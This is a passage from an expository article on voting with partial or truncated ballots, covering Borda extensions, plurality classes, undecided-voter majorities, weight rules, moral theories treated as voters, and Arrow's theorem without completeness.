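Most of the tests use the Mallows model, which generates rankings that cluster around a central one. Each pair of candidates that a ranking orders differently from the central one multiplies that ranking's probability by φ, a number between 0 and 1. At φ = 1, all rankings are equally likely. The table shows how often the short ballots elected the true winner with seven candidates and 500 voters. The harmonic rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on.

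| φ | Borda, top 1 | Borda, top 2 | Copeland, top 2 | Harmonic, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 96.3% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | 77.1% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 95.2% |
| 1 | 39.7% | 58.4% | 42.5% | 85.9% |

Short ballots work well when voters broadly agree, and they work even better as the number of those voters grows. When all rankings are equally likely, adding voters makes little difference. The harmonic rule does best because most of its points come from the top places, which voters still rank on short ballots. With 20 candidates, 2,000 voters and φ = 0.9, ranking six candidates was enough for the harmonic rule, while the other rules needed eight.

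For real data, Ayadi and colleagues used the 3,662 complete ballots from Dublin North in 2002, which Lu and Boutilier had also used. With samples of 50 voters who each listed three of the 12 candidates, the harmonic rule found the true winner 92 percent of the time, the single transferable vote 82 percent, and the other rules about 75 percent. Accuracy rose with larger samples. However, these voters had all been willing to rank all 12 candidates.

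The score ratio can be far worse in theory than Ayadi and colleagues found in simulated elections and on the Dublin ballots. Suppose all the candidates tie on the short ballots and the tie-break elects x. On complete ballots, voters who hadn't listed x might rank it last, while voters who hadn't listed y might rank it just below the candidates they had listed. With 12 candidates, three names per short ballot and no Borda points there for unlisted candidates, y could have about 3.5 times as many Borda points as x on the complete ballots. For the Copeland rule, the ratio has no upper limit.

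### Leaving a candidate off on purpose

Voters may also leave out candidates they could have ranked. This helps them if listing a later choice would hurt an earlier one. A voting rule satisfies later-no-harm if adding names to the end of a ballot never causes a candidate already on it to lose.

The Borda count with no points for unlisted candidates fails this test. In an example from *Strategic Voting Axioms*, five voters elect two of five candidates, and one voter's honest ballot is a, b, c. The totals are 13 for b, 12 for c and 11 for a, so b and c win. If she leaves off c, its total falls to 10, and her two favourites, a and b, win. Giving unlisted candidates the points for the highest empty place removes this incentive but gives voters a new one to rank candidates they have no opinion about.

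The single transferable vote satisfies later-no-harm and later-no-help, which means that adding names to the end of a ballot can neither hurt nor help a candidate already on it. This is because a ballot counts towards a lower choice only after every higher choice has been elected or eliminated. *Strategic Voting Axioms* found that, of the rules it studied, only the single transferable vote and a variant called Meek's method satisfy both properties, and that they still do if voters reorder their lower choices instead of adding to them. A Scottish voter who ranks only her favourite in order to protect him therefore does not improve his chances.

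She might still gain in another way, because her later choices affect which of the other candidates win. Here is an instant-runoff example with 19 voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c, d |
| 4 | b, c, d, a |
| 5 | c, d, b, a |
| 7 | d, c, b, a |

Candidate a drops out first, and its three ballots go to b, which then has 7 votes. Then c drops out with 5, its ballots go to d, and d beats b by 12 to 7. If the first three voters had listed only a, then b would have dropped out next with 4 votes, its ballots would have gone to c, and c would have beaten d by 9 to 7. These voters prefer c to d, so they would have done better with shorter ballots. This doesn't violate later-no-harm, since a loses either way. But the voters would need to know a lot about the other ballots to plan this.

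Terzopoulou identified exactly which scoring rules prevent voters from gaining by leaving out comparisons. The result covers rules that score each option by its position in a voter's partial ranking. A rule of this kind is immune to omission exactly when a voter who prefers x to y can never increase x's lead over y on their ballot by removing comparisons. If some omission did increase the lead, it would change the winner in some election where x and y are nearly level and far ahead of the rest. If no omission can, then no group of like-minded voters can gain by leaving comparisons out.

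The four-voter example shows how a rule can fail. Suppose an option gets a point each time a voter states that it is above a rival. Then b beats a 5 to 4. Voters 1 and 2 prefer a, and their full ballots each give 2 points to a and 1 to b. If they both remove "b above c", their ballots each give 2 points to a and none to b, so a wins 4 to 3.

Terzopoulou's cumulative rule passes because removing comparisons always lowers x's score by at least as much as y's. But a scoring rule that prevents voters from gaining by omitting comparisons can't also prevent them from gaining by inventing comparisons, unless it always gives every option the same score. If neither removing nor adding comparisons can increase x's lead over y, the lead must be the same on every ballot that ranks x above y. Call this lead g. On a ballot that ranks a above b above c, a leads b by g and b leads c by g, so a leads c by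 2g. But a's lead over c must also be g, so g is 0. Terzopoulou proved a similar result for omitting and reversing comparisons.

### Why voters stop

A blank on a ballot could mean that the voter was indifferent, didn't know the candidates, got tired of ranking or was voting strategically. McCune and Naber point out that ballot data can't distinguish between explanations like these. A limit on the number of names can also hide preferences, since a voter who fills all five places in New York may have had a sixth choice. *Slate Size, Policy Caps, and Ballot Completion in Ranked-Choice Elections* found a clear kink in ballot completion at that limit. But Deshpande and colleagues found that the limit didn't explain their result for the mayoral primary, because enough voters had listed fewer than five names.

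The candidates left at the end of a count can suggest whether voters shortened their ballots out of indifference. Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan studied four American instant-runoff elections and thought indifference was an implausible explanation for the many short ballots, because the finalists had such different politics. McCune and Naber looked at the 50 Scottish elections with the highest exhaustion rates, and in 35 of them the contest for the last seat was between two Scottish National Party candidates. Many voters may not have cared which of the two won. If so, completing their ballots by ranking one above the other gives them a preference they don't have.

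## Voting rules that accept partial rankings as they are

If voter 4 really has no preference between a and b, the people counting can use only the one comparison she made. They still need a rule for scoring unranked pairs, because giving a pair no points also affects the totals. Different scoring rules can produce different winners.

### Three extensions of the Borda count

On a complete ballot, the rivals a voter ranks below an option are also the rivals she doesn't rank above it, so counting either gives its Borda points. On a partial ballot these numbers can differ, because an uncompared rival is neither above nor below. This leads to three extensions:

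- The domination count gives an option one point for each rival that the voter ranks below it.
- The non-domination count gives an option one point for each rival that the voter does not rank above it.
- The partial Borda count gives an option two points for each rival below it and one point for each uncompared rival.

Here are the points for a, b and c, in that order, in the four-voter example:

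| Ballot | Domination | Non-domination | Partial Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (a, b, c) | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Voter 2 (a, b, c) | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Voter 3 (b, c, a) | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 4, 2 |
| Voter 4 (b above c) | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Total | 4, 5, 1 | 6, 6, 2 | 10, 11, 3 |

Option b wins under the domination count and the partial Borda count, while a and b tie under the non-domination count. Each rule gives a determined result, which the ordinary Borda count did not. But people who agree on the ballots, and on using the Borda count for complete ballots, can still disagree about the winner.

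Cullinan, Hsiao and Polett (2014), in *A Borda count for partially ordered ballots*, introduced the partial Borda count, which accepts any partial ranking. In each pair of options, the preferred one gets two points, or each gets one if the voter left the pair unranked, so every ballot over three options gives six points in total. Koffi (2015), in *Exploring a Generalized Partial Borda Count Voting System*, looks at other weights, such as giving an option three points for each option ranked below it and one for each option it isn't compared with. With these weights, a complete ballot gives nine points and voter 4's ballot only seven, so voters who compare fewer options have less influence.

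Splitting the points for an unranked pair can give a different score from averaging over the ballot's completions. Voter 4's three completions give b an average of 1⅔ ordinary Borda points, or 3⅓ on the doubled scale, while the partial Borda count gives it 3. The scores differ because ordering one unranked pair can determine the order of another. Averaging takes this into account, but the partial Borda count treats each pair separately.

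A critic could object that the domination and partial Borda counts both turn a missing comparison into a preference. The first three ballots leave a and b tied, so b wins only because voter 4 ranks it above c, and she has no view on whether b is better than a. A defender of the Borda count can reply that comparisons with other options count even on complete ballots. Voter 3, for example, gives b two points more than a because c lies between them. This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully answer the critic. Voter 3 does prefer b to a, and c's position is arguably a sign of how strongly, whereas voter 4 has no preference between a and b whose strength could be estimated.

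### The axioms behind each extension

In 1974, Peyton Young proved that four conditions, or axioms, single out the Borda count among voting rules for complete ballots. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) restates them for rules that produce a group ranking. For rules that produce winners, they are roughly:

- Neutrality: renaming the options changes nothing except the names of the winners.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters would both elect some of the same options, then the combined group elects exactly those shared options.
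- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, her favourite wins.
- Cancellation: if, for every pair of options, equally many voters prefer each one, then all the options tie.

Cullinan and colleagues showed that conditions of this kind also single out the partial Borda count when ballots can be any partial rankings. Cancellation separates it from the other two extensions. Suppose there are two voters and three options, x, y and z. One voter ranks x above y, the other ranks y above x, and neither compares z with x or y.

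| Rule | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination count | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-domination count | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Partial Borda count | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two voters' only preferences cancel out, so the axiom requires a three-way tie, which only the partial Borda count gives. The other two counts have the same problem in larger elections. The non-domination count gives the highest possible score to an option that nobody has compared with anything, so a candidate nobody has heard of always wins or ties for first. The domination count always gives this candidate zero.

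We can also see why the weights must be two to one. Suppose a rule gives α points for each rival below and β for each uncompared rival. If the voters' preferences cancel out, each option is above a rival as often as it is below one. Call this number D. If there are n voters and m options, each option has n(m − 1) possible comparisons, of which 2D were made, so its score is

αD + β(n(m − 1) − 2D) = βn(m − 1) + (α − 2β)D.

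D can differ between options, so the scores are guaranteed to be equal only if α = 2β. Koffi's weights of three and one therefore violate cancellation.

Cancellation is disputable, however, because it treats missing evidence the same as evenly balanced evidence. A group choosing a treasurer might reasonably prefer someone whom half the members rank above a known rival to someone whom none of them can rank.

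### Borda rules for truncated ballots

In *The Borda Class*, Terzopoulou and Endriss compare the extensions on truncated ballots, where the extensions match three of the usual ways of scoring unlisted options. The domination count gives unlisted options no points, the non-domination count gives them the points for the highest empty place, and the partial Borda count, once halved, shares the remaining points equally among them. In their example with four options and the ballots "p, q", "q" and "r, s, p, q", the three extensions give different results.

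| Rule | p | q | r | s | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domination count | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | q |
| Non-domination count | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | p and r tie |
| Partial Borda count, halved | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | p and q tie |

These rules all belong to what Terzopoulou and Endriss call the Borda class. With m options, a rule in this class gives a voter's listed options m − 1, m − 2 and so on, and gives all the unlisted options the same score, which must be lower than that of the last listed option. Two axioms, monotonicity and top-cancellation, single out the class among rules that score options by their position on the ballot. Monotonicity requires that if a voter swaps a winning option with one she had ranked above it, the option she moved up becomes the only winner. Top-cancellation applies cancellation only to the options that every voter has listed ahead of all the rest. If preferences among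 these options are balanced, either all of them must win or none may.

Each rule in the class can then be singled out by one more axiom. For the partial Borda count, that axiom is cancellation among all the options. For the other two rules, suppose a voter who had listed only a and b out of five options adds c to the end of her list.

The domination count satisfies bot-indifference, meaning an option's success doesn't depend on how many others share the bottom of a ballot with it. Options d and e now each share the bottom with one option instead of two, and get no points either way. Under the non-domination count, each drops from 2 points to 1.

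The non-domination count satisfies dom-power, the idea that an option can break a tie with another only by gaining support against it. By adding c, the voter places it above d and e but doesn't change its standing against a and b. The non-domination count gives c 2 points before and after, so c doesn't catch up with a or b, while the domination count raises c from 0 to 2.

Organizers can use the axioms to choose a rule by asking which change to a ballot should not affect the result. But the proofs for the domination and non-domination counts cover only truncated ballots. Voter 4's ballot is not truncated, so of the three characterisations, only the one by Cullinan and colleagues covers the four-voter example.

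### Plurality without a single favourite

A voter with a partial ranking may not have a single favourite for plurality to count. *Voting with Partial Orders* (Endriss and Fioravanti, 2024) gives the example of someone comparing phone apps. She prefers Instagram to Facebook and Facebook to TikTok, and she prefers Gmail to Yahoo. She also uses Uber but can't compare it with the others. Instagram, Gmail and Uber are her top options because she ranks nothing above them. Her bottom options, which she doesn't rank above any other app, are TikTok, Yahoo and Uber.

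Endriss and Fioravanti define a plurality class of rules. On each ballot, all the options outside the top get the same score, no top option gets less than that, and at least one gets more. Every rule in the class works like ordinary plurality if the ballots are complete. They also define three narrower categories, each inside the one before:

| Category | Extra requirement | Example of points for the app user's ballot |
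|---|---|---|
| Plurality class | none | Instagram 2, Gmail 1, Uber 0 (one point per app below) |
| Simple plurality class | a ballot's top options all get the same score | ½ each |
| Monotonic simple plurality class | a top option's lead over the rest never grows as more options share the top | ⅓ each |
| Uniform plurality rule | a top option's lead is the same on every ballot | 1 each |

Voter 4's top options are a and b. Under the uniform rule, a gets points from voters 1, 2 and 4, and b gets points from voters 3 and 4, so a wins 3 to 2. a also wins under every other rule in the simple class, because voter 4 must give a and b the same score and a gets points from two of the other three voters.

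The axioms for this class specify how the top of a ballot should affect the result. Partial faithfulness requires that a lone voter's top options include all the winners. T-congruity requires that new voters can't turn a losing option into a winner unless at least one of them has it at the top. The Borda count violates T-congruity. If the only ballot is a, b, c, then a wins. If a voter with the ballot c, b, a joins, all three options have 2 points, so b becomes a joint winner although neither voter ranks it first.

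Endriss and Fioravanti prove that the plurality class contains exactly the rules that satisfy partial faithfulness, T-congruity and four standard conditions: anonymity, neutrality, consistency and continuity. Anonymity means that the voters' names don't matter, and continuity means that a small group can't overturn the result of a sufficiently large one, although it can break ties. The four standard conditions single out the rules that score options by their position on the ballot, and partial faithfulness and T-congruity then determine the scores. If second place were worth more than third, for example, an option could lose an election and then win once enough new voters ranked it second, which T-congruity forbids.

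Stronger axioms give the narrower classes. Full faithfulness requires that when there is only one voter, all her top options win. Those options must then have equal scores, which gives the simple class. The monotonic class needs contraction, which requires that if a voter removes some options from her top set, any winner still in the set keeps winning. A stronger version of contraction also protects winners that were never in her top set. The remaining top options then can't gain on those winners, so top options must lead the others by the same amount on every ballot, as they do under the uniform rule.

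Uniform plurality has the same problem with unknown candidates as the non-domination count. An option that no voter has compared with anything counts as a top option on every ballot, so it gets a point from each voter. Full faithfulness makes this hard to avoid, because it requires the app user's ballot to support Uber as much as Instagram. A rule that gives top options one point for each option below them gives Uber no points, but it satisfies only partial faithfulness.

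Anti-plurality elects the option that the fewest voters put last. Endriss and Fioravanti extend it similarly, giving the same score to all options outside a voter's bottom and a lower score to at least one bottom option. B-congruity, the counterpart of T-congruity, requires a winner to keep winning when new voters join who do not have it at the bottom. In the four-voter example, b is never at the bottom of a ballot, so it wins under every rule in this class. Option a is both a top and a bottom option for voter 4. Her ballot therefore supports a as much as b under simple plurality rules, but under anti-plurality it counts against a or, at best, does not help it.

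### Majorities with undecided voters

Pairwise majority needs no points, but the counters must decide how many voters make a majority when some are undecided. In the four-voter example, a leads b by 2 to 1 with voter 4 undecided, a leads c by 2 to 1 with voter 4 undecided, and b leads c by 4 to 0. Heitzig defines ten kinds of majority for such cases. These are the main ones that count strict preferences:

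| Majority for x over y | Voters in the denominator | Does a beat b? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | all voters | no, 2 of 4 |
| Semi-relative | voters who express a preference between some two available options | 2 of 4, so no (yes if c is unavailable) |
| Relative | voters who compare x with y, including those who call them equal | yes, 2 of 3 |
| Proportional | voters who prefer x or prefer y | yes, 2 of 3 |
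| Persuaded | all voters, with the undecided joining the larger side | yes, 3 of 4 |

Under relative majority, a beats both b and c, so it is the Condorcet winner. Under absolute majority, the only win is b over c, so a and b are both undefeated and the group has to choose between them in some other way.

The semi-relative version is a compromise, but its result depends on which options are available. When c is available, voter 4 counts, and a has only 2 votes out of 4 against b. If c drops out, she has no preference between the remaining options, so she no longer counts, and a beats b with 2 votes out of 3. Heitzig regards this as a possible problem, and he thinks the persuaded version relies on questionable assumptions about how people behave.

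Heitzig favours relative majorities. One of his reasons is that a voter who calls two options equal should not have the same effect as one who is undecided. Consider a jury of ten choosing between x and y for an award, in which one juror prefers x:

| The other nine jurors | Absolute | Relative | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| rate x and y as equal | 1 of 10, no majority | 1 of 10, no majority | 1 of 1, x wins |
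| are undecided | 1 of 10, no majority | 1 of 1, x wins | 1 of 1, x wins |

Only relative majority treats the two juries differently. If nine jurors think the candidates are equally good, Heitzig thinks it is wiser to draw lots than to reject y because of one juror. If the nine are undecided, relative majority in effect lets them delegate the decision to the one juror who has a view.

This argument works well if undecided voters mean to delegate. But suppose 1,000 voters have to choose an option, and three of them rank an option nobody else has heard of above everything else. If the other 997 don't compare it with anything, it beats every rival by 3 votes to 0 and is the Condorcet winner by relative majority, though those 997 voters never meant to hand over the decision. Requiring an absolute majority prevents this, but also lets undecided voters block a decision they would have been happy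 to leave to others. A group could instead require a minimum number of voters to compare two options before the result counts.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle in which every option loses to another. To handle such cycles, Heitzig treats a majority for y over x as an argument against x. Option x remains acceptable only if a chain of majorities of the same kind, each at least as strong, leads from x back to y. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by 2 votes out of 3, such a chain answers every argument, so all three options are acceptable. In the four-voter example, no chain answers the relative majority for a over b, because b beats only c and c beats nothing, so only a is acceptable.

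Majority rules achieve this by giving up consistency. Terzopoulou gives an example with three voters and five options, where the winners are the options that beat the most rivals by a strict majority. Options a, b and c tie. A fourth voter who ranks a first and b second would elect a alone, so consistency requires the four voters together to elect only a. But a and b still beat the same number of rivals, so they tie.

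### Should shorter ballots count for more?

A voter who compares every pair of three options makes three comparisons, while voter 4 makes one. One could argue that voter 4 should have less influence because she has expressed less, or that each of her comparisons should count for more so that all voters have the same influence. The same choice arises when one student grades three essays out of twenty, which gives 3 comparisons, and another grades all twenty, which gives 190.

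Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, study this with what they call weight rules. Each comparison on a ballot has a weight that depends only on how many comparisons the ballot contains. The rule then chooses the outcome whose comparisons match those on the ballots with the greatest total weight. Two weightings matter most:

- Constant weights: every comparison counts the same, however long the ballot is.
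- Equal-and-even weights: each voter has a total weight of 1, divided equally among her comparisons, so each comparison on a ballot with k of them has weight 1/k.

Terzopoulou and Endriss ask which weighting follows from simple fairness principles. One of these, restricted majoritarianism, applies when nobody compares x or y with any other option, so the contest between them is separate from the rest of the election. In that case, if more voters rank x above y than the reverse, the group should rank x above y. This principle is weak because it avoids majority cycles, but it still requires the weights to be constant.

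1. Let w_k be the weight of a comparison on a ballot with k comparisons, and w_l its weight on a ballot with l comparisons.
2. Take an odd number n of voters. Let (n − 1)/2 of them submit ballots of size k that include "x above y", and (n + 1)/2 submit ballots of size l that include "y above x". All their other comparisons concern other options.
3. More voters rank y above x, so the group must too. The rule does this only if (n + 1)/2 × w_l is greater than (n − 1)/2 × w_k.
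4. Therefore w_k/w_l is less than (n + 1)/(n − 1), which equals 1 + 2/(n − 1).
5. This holds for every odd n above 1. As n grows, the limit approaches 1, so w_k can't be greater than w_l. Swapping k and l shows that w_l can't be greater than w_k, so the two are equal.

Even a small difference in weight can therefore overturn a majority. If comparisons on ballots of one size have weight 1.01 and those on ballots of another size have weight 1, then 101 voters with the heavier ballots outweigh 102 voters with the lighter ones, by 102.01 to 102.

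Under constant weights, though, voters can gain influence by making pacts. Suppose one voter cares only about x over y and another only about z over w. If each of them submits both comparisons, each comparison appears on two ballots instead of one, which doubles each voter's influence on the pair they care about. Terzopoulou and Endriss use the name "splitting" for the principle that such pacts should not change the result. Single splitting is the same principle restricted to voters who start with one comparison each. If k of these voters pool their comparisons, each comparison goes from one ballot with weight w_1 to k ballots with weight w_k each. The result is unaffected in every election only if k × w_k = w_1, so only equal-and-even weights, which are inversely proportional to ballot size, satisfy single splitting.

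Arbitrary splitting extends the principle to voters whose ballots have different lengths, and no weight rule satisfies it. Equal-and-even weights are the only candidate, and they fail in this example:

| | Voter A | Voter B | Voter C | Weight for x over y | Weight for y over x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pact | y over x | x over y | z over w, u over v | 1 | 1 |
| After B and C pool their ballots | y over x | all three of B's and C's comparisons | all three of B's and C's comparisons | ⅔ | 1 |

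Before the pact, x and y are tied. Afterwards, "x over y" appears on two ballots but has a weight of only ⅓ on each, so y finishes above x. Voter B's single comparison had full weight until B added two of C's.

So no weight rule satisfies both restricted majoritarianism and any of these splitting principles. A group must decide whether it cares more about following a majority on an isolated pair or about not rewarding pacts. Equal-and-even weights are attractive if voters care about different issues and can easily coordinate. If voters can't easily coordinate, it is hard to justify a result in which 102 people lose to 101 because of how many other questions they answered.

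### One set of ballots, two different leaders

These results hold whether the group wants a complete ranking, a single winner or a committee, with restricted majoritarianism adjusted slightly for the last two. But the type of outcome does affect who comes first. With constant weights, the comparisons in the four-voter example add up to 2 for a over b, 1 for b over a, 2 for a over c, 1 for c over a, and 4 for b over c. The best collective ranking is the one that agrees with the most comparisons:

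| Collective ranking | Comparisons it agrees with |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 |
| b, a, c | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 |
| b, c, a | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 |
| a, c, b | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 |
| c, a, b | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 |
| c, b, a | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |

The group's ranking is a, b, c. A single winner, however, only has to be above each of its rivals, and the order of the rivals doesn't matter. Choosing a agrees with 2 + 2 = 4 comparisons, choosing b with 1 + 4 = 5, and choosing c with 1 + 0 = 1, so b wins. The four comparisons for b over c count toward b as a single winner, but they don't help b beat a for first place in the ranking, because c is below b whether a or b is first.

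Equal-and-even weights also make b the single winner and a, b, c the best ranking. They triple the weight of voter 4's comparison relative to the others, so b's lead as a single winner grows proportionally, from 5 against 4 to 7/3 against 4/3.

Weight rules for a single winner and weight rules for rankings can disagree even when every ballot is complete, so the gap in voter 4's ballot doesn't cause the disagreement here. With complete ballots, every weight rule for a single winner gives the Borda count, and every weight rule for rankings gives a method that John Kemeny proposed in 1959, which chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences. Who came first therefore depends on whether the group is choosing a single winner or a ranking.

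How hard the result is to compute also depends on whether the rule returns a single winner or a ranking. A computer can quickly find the single winner under any weight rule, even though finding the possible winners under the Borda count is NP-complete. Finding the best ranking is at least as hard as it is under Kemeny's method, which has no known fast algorithm.

### Moral theories as voters

Partial rankings can also come up when one person has to decide what to do and is unsure which moral theory is true. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, models this person as having a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in each theory, with the credences adding up to 1. Each theory orders the available options by how choice-worthy they are. Some theories are merely ordinal, meaning they rank the options but do not specify how much better one is than another, so the options' values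 cannot be averaged across these theories.

MacAskill proposes treating the theories as voters and using a Borda count weighted by credence. An option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The person multiplies each score by her credence in that theory, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total.

MacAskill assumes complete rankings when he develops this account and deals with incomparable values separately. But a theory that recognises several basic values may be unable to compare some options. His formula still works if this happens. Below minus above equals the partial Borda score minus the number of rivals, which is the same for every option, so the natural extension of his proposal is the partial Borda count. Suppose a person has the following credences in three theories, which match the ballots in the four-voter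 example:

| Theory | Credence | Ranking | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.5 | a, b, c | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| T2 | 0.25 | b, c, a | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| T3 | 0.25 | b above c, and nothing else | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.75 | −1.25 |

Under the extended Borda count, the person should do b. But without T3, a and b would be tied, and T3 ranks neither above the other. Her credence in T3 has settled a choice on which T3 gives no guidance. The problem gets worse with more inferior versions of b. If T3 ranks b above ten of them instead of one, its score for b rises from 1 to 10 while its score for a stays at 0, even though T3 compares a with b exactly as before. This is a serious objection to the extended Borda count, because on moral questions a gap in a ranking may be a considered judgment that two values cannot be compared.

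Approval voting avoids this problem. Each voter approves of as many options as she likes, and the option with the most approvals wins. A theory can count as approving of every option it permits, which in a theory with gaps means every option that it ranks nothing above. T1 permits only a, T2 permits only b, and T3 permits both. Weighted by credence, a gets 0.75, b gets 0.5 and c gets 0, so the person should do a. This is the uniform plurality rule with credences in place of numbers of voters. It is simple, it never turns a gap into a preference, and adding inferior versions of b doesn't affect the result. Unlike the Borda count, it also doesn't assume that every step in a ranking is the same size, an assumption that a merely ordinal theory doesn't support.

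The strongest reply is that approval voting throws away too much information. MacAskill gives the example of Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto. She is fairly confident that animal welfare has no moral value, in which case the two meals are equally choice-worthy, but she also gives some credence to a view on which the risotto is better. She should clearly order the risotto, because it is better on one view and worse on none. Approval voting gets this right. But suppose we add a bland lentil soup to the menu:

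| View | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare doesn't matter | 0.7 | risotto and foie gras are equal, and both are better than the soup |
| Animal welfare matters a great deal | 0.3 | soup, then risotto (which contains cheese), then foie gras |

The risotto and the foie gras now both have 0.7 in approvals, and the soup has 0.3. Approval voting therefore lets Jane order the foie gras, even though it is still never better than the risotto and is worse on one of her views. MacAskill's Borda count gives 0.7 to the risotto, 0.1 to the foie gras and −0.8 to the soup. All these scores stay the same if the first view can't compare the risotto with the foie gras instead of ranking them as equal, so approval voting also has this problem when rankings have gaps.

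A supporter of approval voting could break the tie with a second rule, but a similar problem can affect which option wins. In another of MacAskill's cases, Susan, a doctor, has a drug that could cure one human patient or two chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare has no moral value and that it matters as much as ours. Splitting the drug is worth 99 on the first view, where the best option is worth 100, and 199 on the second, where the best is worth 200. Not splitting it seems reckless. But each view ranks another option slightly higher, so neither permits splitting, and it gets no approvals. The Borda count does only a little better, because it ties all three options. MacAskill would use neither rule here, since both views measure how much better one option is than another, and Susan can calculate an expected value.

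Approval voting could give the right answer in Susan's case if each view approved of every option that was nearly as good as its best one. But MacAskill introduced voting for merely ordinal theories, which don't contain the information needed to identify those options.

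## Arrow's theorem when rankings may have gaps

Each of the rules for partial ballots fails some test that looks reasonable. Arrow proved the same of rules that turn complete ballots into a complete group ranking. If the group ranking may have gaps, his conditions can all be met, but the group leaves many pairs unranked. If only the ballots may have gaps, the conditions are even harder to satisfy.

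### Arrow's conditions

Arrow studied rules that turn the voters' rankings into one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions, which are roughly:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that the voters might submit.
- Group ordering: the result is always complete and transitive, though it may contain ties.
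- Unanimity: if every voter ranks x above y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ordering of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose every preference for one option over another is also the group's.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least two voters and three options.

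The Borda count violates independence. Among the first three voters in the four-voter example, a and b tie with 4 points each. If voter 3 changes her ballot from b, c, a to b, a, c, then a has 5 points and beats b, although no voter has changed how she ranks a against b. Pairwise majority satisfies independence, but it can produce a cycle, so it fails the group ordering condition.

Arrow defended the unrestricted domain by arguing that a group chooses its rule before it knows what its members want. He accepted that the condition is too strong if the group already knows something about their preferences. For example, if people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of his own slice, the rule need not handle a voter who wants less pie.

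A dictator in Arrow's sense need not have any power. The Encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, who has no opinions of his own and always copies the person next to him. On a committee of three that uses majority voting, he is never on the losing side, so he counts as a dictator. An unrestricted domain rules this out, because the rule must also handle cases in which Zelig disagrees with everyone else.

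### Where the proof uses completeness

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, identifies the step of the proof that requires a complete group ranking. Call a set of voters decisive if the group ranks x above y whenever all of them do. Unanimity makes the whole electorate decisive. The proof then shows that every decisive set with two or more members contains a smaller decisive set, and repeating this argument leaves a single decisive voter.

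Suppose voters 1 and 2 together are decisive. Voter 1 ranks x over y over z, voter 2 ranks z over x over y, and everyone else ranks y over z over x.

1. Voters 1 and 2 both rank x above y, so the group does too.
2. The group ranking is complete, so it either puts x above z or puts z at least level with x.
3. If it puts x above z, voter 1 has prevailed alone, because everyone else ranks z above x.
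4. If it puts z at least level with x, then z is also above y, because x is above y. Voter 2 has prevailed alone, because everyone else ranks y above z.

If a voter prevails on one pair of alternatives when everyone else disagrees with her, she prevails on every pair. Suppose the group ranks x above z whenever voter 1 does and everyone else ranks z above x. Let voter 1 rank x above z and z above w, and let the others all rank z above both x and w. The group ranks x above z because voter 1 does, and z above w because everyone does, so it ranks x above w. The others could have ordered x and w either way, so by independence the group ranks x above w whenever voter 1 does. Similar arguments cover every other pair, so voter 1 is a dictator. For a larger decisive set, the proof uses two parts of the set in place of voters 1 and 2.

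If the group may leave x and z unranked, step 2 fails because neither voter's preference has to prevail. The argument therefore does not prove that there is a dictator.

### The Pareto rule and three kinds of dictator

The Pareto rule ranks one option above another if every voter does, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. It satisfies unanimity by definition, and independence because its ranking of each pair depends only on how voters rank that pair. Its results are transitive, since voters who all rank x above y and y above z also all rank x above z. No voter is a dictator, because any other voter's disagreement leaves a pair unranked.

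In the four-voter example, the only comparison all four voters agree on is b above c. The group ranking therefore places b above c and leaves every other pair unranked, which happens to match voter 4's ballot.

Pini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of dictator for rankings with gaps:

| Kind | What is always true of the group ranking |
|---|---|
| Strong dictator | It is identical to her ballot. |
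| Dictator | If she ranks x above y, it has x above y. |
| Weak dictator | If she ranks x above y, it has x above y or leaves them unranked. |

The "lex" rule shows that a dictator need not be a strong dictator. It puts the voters in a fixed order and, on each pair, follows the first voter who is not indifferent. The voter who is first in the order is a dictator, but others break her ties, so the group ranking may differ from hers.

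A rule can have any number of weak dictators, though only one dictator. Under the Pareto rule, every voter is a weak dictator, because the group never reverses a voter's ranking of any pair. Every voter is also a weak dictator under a rule that ignores the ballots and leaves every pair unranked. Being a weak dictator therefore doesn't guarantee a voter any power to get what she wants, and gives her at most a veto.

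If the group ranking must be complete, any weak dictator is a dictator. So the Pareto rule meets Arrow's condition partly because the condition rules out less when the group ranking may have gaps.

### Every rule gives someone a veto

One might hope for a better rule than the Pareto rule that also leaves a few pairs unranked. Weymark proved that there isn't much choice. He kept complete ballots, unanimity and independence, and required the group ranking to be transitive but not complete. Under every such rule, there is exactly one set of voters, which he calls an oligarchy, with two properties:

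- If all its members rank x above y, so does the group.
- If two members rank x and y in opposite ways, the group leaves them unranked.

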